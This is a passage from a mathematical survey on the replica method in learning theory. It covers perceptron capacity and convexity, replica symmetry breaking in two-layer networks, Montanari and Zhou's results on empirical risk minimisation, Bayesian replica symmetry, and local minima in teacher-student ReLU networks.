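For whole n, Z^n is the fraction of all sets of n weight vectors in which every vector stores every example. Hold the n vectors still and draw one random example. The numbers u_a = y(w^(a)·x)/√N are then Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of u_a and u_b is w^(a)·w^(b)/N, the overlap Q_ab. The examples are independent, so averaging over all of them gives the same probability P times over, and the action is

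S(Q) = ½ log det Q + α log Pr(u_1 ≥ κ, …, u_n ≥ κ).

*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (Franz, Parisi and colleagues, 2017) derives the general version of this formula, for any penalty on violated constraints. The volume term is the same as for a spherical spin glass, and only the term that favours large overlaps differs.

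If all the overlaps equal q, one can write u_a = √q z + √(1−q) g_a, where the standard normal variable z is common to all replicas and each g_a belongs to one. As n goes to zero, this gives

(1/N) log Z = ½[log(1−q) + q/(1−q)] + α E[log Φ((√q z − κ)/√(1−q))],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For κ=0 and small α, the stationary value is q ≈ 2α/π. The examples therefore act like an external field, since they push all solutions towards the same side of the sphere. As α grows, the solutions draw together, and q reaches 1 at

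α_c = 1/E[(z+κ)_+²],

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. This gives two examples per weight for κ=0 and 0.52 for κ=1.

### Why convexity makes the ansatz correct

For κ ≥ 0 the set of solutions is convex on the sphere, meaning that the shorter arc between any two solutions consists of solutions. For example, the midpoint of the arc is the average of the two solutions, lengthened to reach the sphere. The average satisfies y(w·x)/√N ≥ κ, and lengthening it multiplies the left-hand side by a number greater than 1, which preserves the inequality because κ ≥ 0.

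A convex set of solutions cannot split into separate clusters. If it contained two clusters of equal volume, the points halfway between them would also belong to it, and by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality they would fill at least as much volume as either cluster. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula rigorously in 2003.

The replicon condition has the same form as before, with the data in place of ξ''. If f(h) is the logarithm of the probability that a constraint holds given the common part h = √q z, the condition is

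α(1−q)² E[f''(h)²] ≤ 1.

Above the capacity, Franz and colleagues minimise a squared penalty for the violated constraints, and the condition simplifies to Φ(κ) ≤ E[(z+κ)_+²], which does not depend on α. The right-hand side equals Φ(κ) + κE[(z+κ)_+], where the average is always positive, so the condition holds for κ ≥ 0 and fails for κ < 0. Replica symmetry therefore breaks exactly where the problem stops being convex. *Surfing on minima of isostatic landscapes* (2020) reports that, with a linear penalty, replica symmetry similarly starts to break at the line between landscapes with one minimum and landscapes with many.

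### Negative margins

A negative margin allows the perceptron to get examples slightly wrong. *The simplest model of jamming* (2015) treats this problem as placing a particle on the sphere to avoid randomly placed round obstacles. The allowed region around an obstacle is not convex. If κ=−0.5 and two orthogonal weight vectors both give y(w·x)/√N = −0.5 on some example, both satisfy the constraint, but halfway along the arc between them the value is −0.5×√2 ≈ −0.71, which violates it.

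The replica-symmetric capacity at κ=−0.5 is 4.77, which cannot be right. At capacity, the replica-symmetric solution puts a fraction Φ(κ) of the examples exactly at the margin, which here means 1.47N equalities. A weight vector has only N coordinates, so for random data it cannot satisfy more than N of them. In the full-RSB solution of Franz and colleagues, the number of equalities is N for every negative margin. The replica-symmetric value is still an upper bound on the capacity. This follows from Gordon's comparison theorem, much as the bound √ξ'(1) on the maximum of a spin glass follows from the Sudakov-Fernique theorem.

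Far below capacity, replica symmetry can hold even though the solution space is not convex. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) proves Gardner's formula for every κ ≤ 0 when α is below a small universal constant. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (2023) finds that, in the replica-symmetric region, the solution space is star-shaped at small α. Some rare solutions with large margins connect to most other solutions by arcs of solutions, although two typical solutions may not.

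The sequence of phases as α increases depends on the margin κ. According to Franz and colleagues, for κ slightly below zero the model passes continuously from replica symmetry to full RSB. For more negative margins, there is a one-step RSB phase in between. For still more negative margins, the solution space first splits into exponentially many clusters while the replica-symmetric free energy remains correct, as physicists predict for the p=3 model just below its dynamical temperature. These phase boundaries come from replica calculations. *The negative spherical perceptron*, a 2026 preprint by Aronow and Lopatto cited in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (2026), also treats the capacity and full RSB of this model.

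### The capacity of wide two-layer networks

*Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) applies the same method to a network with a hidden layer. Each of the K hidden units receives its own block of N/K inputs, has a weight vector on its own sphere, and applies an activation function φ to its weighted sum. The network's output is the sign of a sum, with fixed coefficients, of the hidden units' outputs. As before, the labels are random, and the margin is zero.

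When K is large (but much smaller than N), the sum over hidden units is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The network therefore has the same action as the perceptron, except that the covariance of u_a and u_b is now a function of Q_ab determined by φ. Taking q to 1 in the replica-symmetric solution gives

α_c = 2E[φ'(g)²]/Var(φ(g)),

where g is a standard normal variable. For a linear φ this is 2, the perceptron's capacity. A Gaussian inequality due to Poincaré makes the numerator at least twice the variance, so in this approximation every nonlinear activation increases the capacity. For ReLU the formula gives 2π/(π−1) ≈ 2.934.

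A nonlinear activation also makes the solution space non-convex, and the replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable well before the network is full.

| | ReLU | Tanh | Erf | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α at which replica symmetry becomes unstable | 1.721 | 1.753 | 1.720 | 1.806 |
| Capacity, replica-symmetric | 2.934 | 2.356 | 2.451 | 2.424 |
| Capacity, one-step RSB | 2.664 | 2.306 | 2.375 | 2.386 |
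| Capacity, full RSB | 2.650 | 2.305 | 2.373 | 2.384 |

The replica-symmetric capacity is too high by 11% for ReLU and by about 2% for tanh and swish. One step of symmetry breaking removes nearly all of the error, as it did for the maximum of a mixed spin glass. The values in the last row are precise but unproved. Annesi and colleagues solved the replica equations with 100 steps of symmetry breaking and extrapolated to the capacity using an unproved scaling law.

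They then tested whether gradient descent can reach these capacities. They trained perceptrons with margins of −0.5 and −1.5 for up to two million passes through the data, and two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units for up to 100,000. As N grew, the change from success to failure sharpened but stayed below the predicted capacity in every case.

For the perceptron, at least part of this gap seems specific to gradient descent. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020) proves that a message-passing algorithm finds solutions whenever the distribution of overlaps between typical solutions has no gap. It does not prove that any pair (κ, α) meets this condition, but the replica solution predicts that many do, including some right up to capacity.

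A gap in the typical overlaps does not always make the problem hard either. Annesi and colleagues point out that one can sometimes close the gap by raising the margin or adding examples, then solve this more demanding problem, whose solution also solves the original. A rare solution may be easy to find even when all the typical ones are hard to find, so such a gap is weaker evidence of hardness than the overlap gap property, which concerns all pairs of solutions.

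### Labels that carry a signal

In practice, labels depend on the inputs. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Montanari and Zhou, 2026) studies a multi-index model, in which each label depends only on noise and the input's projections onto k unknown directions. The learner fits a function of m projections by minimising the empirical risk, the average loss over the P training examples. Both k and m stay fixed while P and N grow with P/N → α. The learner could be a two-layer network with m hidden units. One first optimises the directions of its weight vectors with everything else held fixed. The number of variables left to optimise then does not grow with N.

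Their main example has one true direction w_* and one neuron. The labels are

y = √λ·φ(w_*·x/√N) + noise,

where the noise is standard normal and λ measures the strength of the signal. The learner looks for the w on the sphere that maximises the correlation between the labels and σ(w·x/√N). Its activation σ can differ from the true function φ, since a learner rarely knows how nature produced the labels.

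Montanari and Zhou summarise earlier work on this problem as showing a transition at a value α_tr, the trivialisation threshold. With more data than this, the objective has a unique global maximiser, which overlaps positively with w_*, and efficient algorithms can find it. With less data, the weights that maximise the objective may be nearly orthogonal to w_*. Alternatively, a good maximiser may exist, but efficient algorithms cannot find it or the objective is not strongly concave near it. The threshold can be zero or infinite.

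When the labels carry a signal, the examples all favour w_*, and enough of them restore replica symmetry, as a strong external field does in a spin glass. By contrast, in storage problems made non-convex by a negative margin or nonlinear hidden units, the random labels impose conflicting constraints, and adding examples eventually breaks replica symmetry.

### What is proved about one neuron

Montanari and Zhou use the replica method to derive a Parisi-type formula for the global maximum at general α, which they state as a conjecture. Suppose there is one neuron, that with unlimited data the best w would be w_* or −w_*, and that the expected score still has a nonzero slope there. They prove that the minimiser in the Parisi formula is then replica symmetric for large enough α, and that the predicted overlap r with w_* satisfies 1−r² ≤ C/α for some constant C. Together with earlier theorems,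 this proves the replica prediction in this regime, under some technical conditions.

The replica-symmetric formula also describes overfitting. Let h(y,u) be the score for a label y and a projection u, and let G be the projection of an input on w_*. On new data, the learner's projection is rG + √(1−r²)Z, where Z is an independent standard normal variable. On the training data it is

rG + √(1−r²)(Z+U),

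where U can depend on the example and is chosen to give the best average score, subject to E[U²] ≤ 1/α. The best case is easy to check with random labels and h = yu. The formula then gives r=0, U = y/√α and a training score of 1/√α. Direct calculation agrees, since the best w points along the sum of all the vectors yx and has an average score of √(N/P). With 100 examples per weight, the learner scores 0.1 on its training data and zero on new data.

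For smaller α, Montanari and Zhou analyse a two-stage algorithm. It first runs ordinary approximate message passing for a fixed number of iterations, which brings it close to a fixed point inside the sphere whose overlap with w_* is r. It then moves outwards to the sphere in small, nearly orthogonal steps, like the incremental algorithms for spin glasses. The second stage improves the training score only by fitting the noise, because it leaves r unchanged and the test error depends only on r.

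They prove what training and test errors the algorithm reaches, and that no other choice of its internal functions gives a better training score. By analogy with spin glasses, they expect that no polynomial-time algorithm does better, but they do not prove a matching limit.

### A mixed spin glass with a signal

This learning problem turns into a spherical spin glass when there are many examples and each is very noisy. Montanari and Zhou first let P and N grow with P/N → α, then let α go to infinity and λ to zero so that αλ approaches a fixed number ᾱ. Almost all of each label is now noise. At two weight vectors with overlap R, the covariance of the learner's outputs is

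ξ(R) = Σ σ_k² R^k,

where the σ_k are the coefficients of σ in Hermite polynomials, a standard set of orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian variables. (Subtracting a constant from σ removes the k=0 term.) Multiplying the outputs by independent noise and adding up many examples gives a random function that is approximately Gaussian, with covariance proportional to ξ(R). After rescaling, the objective is

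H(w) + N√ᾱ·Σ φ_kσ_k r^k,

where H is a mixed spherical spin glass with mixture ξ, r is the overlap of w with w_*, and the φ_k are the Hermite coefficients of φ.

The mixture comes from the activation function, and the randomness comes from noise in the labels. The 2015 derivation gave a pure model, with terms of a single degree, but here a single neuron can produce terms of every degree, and the model keeps both the inputs and the signal. However, this equivalence covers only one neuron in a special limit of very weak signals.

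For a given r, Montanari and Zhou's formula for the value that efficient algorithms reach is

√ᾱ·Σ φ_kσ_k r^k + √((q−r²)ξ'(q)) + ∫_q^1 √ξ''(t) dt,

where q minimises ξ'(q)/(q−r²). They prove that the algorithm attains the best value of this expression if its first stage can reach the required r, which is always the case when ᾱ is large enough. For r=0 it reduces to the algorithmic energy of a spin glass in a field. If the minimum is at q=1, the integral vanishes and the formula is replica symmetric. This happens when

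ξ''(1)(1−r²) ≤ ξ'(1).

A stronger signal increases r and makes the condition easier to satisfy.

### How closely gradient descent matched

Montanari and Zhou compared these predictions with projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves the weights back to the sphere. They used N=100 and 20,000 examples, varied ᾱ from 0 to 10, and averaged over 100 runs. The true function φ was ReLU. In one experiment the learner used the wrong activation, σ(u) = u + √2(u²−1). Gradient descent came close to the predicted training score, test score and overlap with w_* in this experiment, as it did when the learner also used ReLU and when its activation combined a linear term with a quadratic or cubic one.

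However, most of these landscapes are easy by spin-glass standards. The activation u + √2(u²−1) gives ξ(t) = t + 4t², which is a p=2 model in a field. Here ξ''(1) = 8 and ξ'(1) = 9, so the condition for replica symmetry holds for every r, and there is no gap between the algorithmic value and the maximum.

A ReLU learner gives ξ''(t) = 1/(2π√(1−t²)), which is infinite at t=1 because of the kink in the activation. Replica symmetry therefore fails in this limit whenever r<1. This is consistent with the theorem for large α, because the theorem's threshold can depend on λ, which goes to zero here. But ξ''^(−1/2) is concave, so the model has full RSB, and algorithms can again get arbitrarily close to the maximum. With no signal, the overlaps of near-optimal weights fill the interval from about 0.94 to 1, and the replica-symmetric value is too high by 0.9%.

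Only the cubic activations can produce a landscape with a gap, and the gap is small. The strongest one has ξ(t) = t + 25t³. Without a signal, its landscape is that of a p=3 spin glass with a field of 0.2, scaled by five. Before scaling, the algorithmic value is 1.665 and the maximum is at most 1.676. At N=100, finite-size effects could easily be as large as this gap. The experiments are good evidence that gradient descent reaches roughly the predicted level, but they cannot show whether it stops at the algorithmic limit or exceeds it.

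In these experiments, Bayes AMP, a message-passing algorithm that uses the true data model, recovered w_* much better than either gradient descent or the two-stage algorithm when ᾱ was small and the learner's activation was wrong. The difference grew with the degree and size of the nonlinear term, because a more flexible σ fits more of the noise.

### When the learner knows the data model

Bayes AMP targets the posterior distribution, the distribution of w_* given the data. A learner who knows how w_* and the data were generated can, in principle, sample from it. Replica symmetry holds for such a learner under very general conditions, even when the posterior has no convexity.

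This follows from the Nishimori identity, a consequence of Bayes' rule. Drawing the truth w_* first and then the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then w_* from the posterior. Given the data, w_* therefore has the same distribution as a posterior sample. In replica language, w_* is one more replica, and the overlap of a sample with w_* has the same distribution as the overlap of two samples.

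If the posterior consisted of a few distant clusters of comparable weight, the overlap would take several values. An extremely noisy measurement of every coordinate of w_* would then single out the cluster that contains w_*, because distant clusters differ in a number of coordinates proportional to N and the weak evidence from each adds up. The measurement can be so weak that it barely changes the free energy. A spin glass has no true configuration to measure, so this argument does not apply to it.

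Barbier (2019), in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*, uses this idea to prove that the overlap concentrates in the whole phase diagram if one adds a suitable small perturbation of this kind. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) extends the result to overlaps of more than two samples.

This guarantee does not hold for ordinary loss minimisation. A minimiser of the training loss is not a posterior sample, even if the learner has the right activation, so w_* does not behave like another replica. One then needs separate parameters for the overlap r with the truth and the overlap q between near-optimal weights, and q need not take a single value. The ReLU neuron trained on ReLU data is an example.

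Replica symmetry in the Bayesian setting does not make learning easy. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews a perceptron with ±1 weights that learns from labels produced by another such perceptron. The posterior is uniform over all weight vectors that fit the data, so the Nishimori identity applies. Below α≈1.25, exponentially many vectors fit the data, but the typical ones are isolated and far apart. The learning algorithms that succeed find rare, dense clusters of solutions, and researchers conjecture that learning becomes hard above α≈1.1, where these clusters break up.

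### Local minima that remain with unlimited data

In the single-neuron problem, noise makes the landscape rugged, and enough data can smooth it out. Networks with several hidden units can have poor local minima even without noise. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, study a two-layer ReLU network that learns from another such network with M hidden units. They use the population loss, the expected loss on new data, so the landscape has no randomness from a finite training set.

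The loss depends only on the overlaps between neurons' weight vectors (not between replicas), both within the learner and between the learner and the teacher. This reduces the search for minima to a small set of equations that do not involve the input dimension. When the learner also has M hidden units, the local minima form families, each with its own loss. In each family, a certain number of the learner's units point away from the teacher's weight vectors. The other units compensate for the error, which cancels the gradient and keeps the misaligned units from turning round.

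Huang and colleagues followed the training dynamics from 10,000 random starting points for M=17. With 17 hidden units, many runs ended at one of these discrete loss values above zero. With one extra unit, some families remained, but with two extra units, nearly all runs reached a loss close to zero.

A random function on the sphere with no preferred direction cannot reproduce these minima, because they come from how the fit to the teacher is divided among the hidden units. Adding hidden units removes most of these minima. More data would not remove them, because the population loss already assumes unlimited data.
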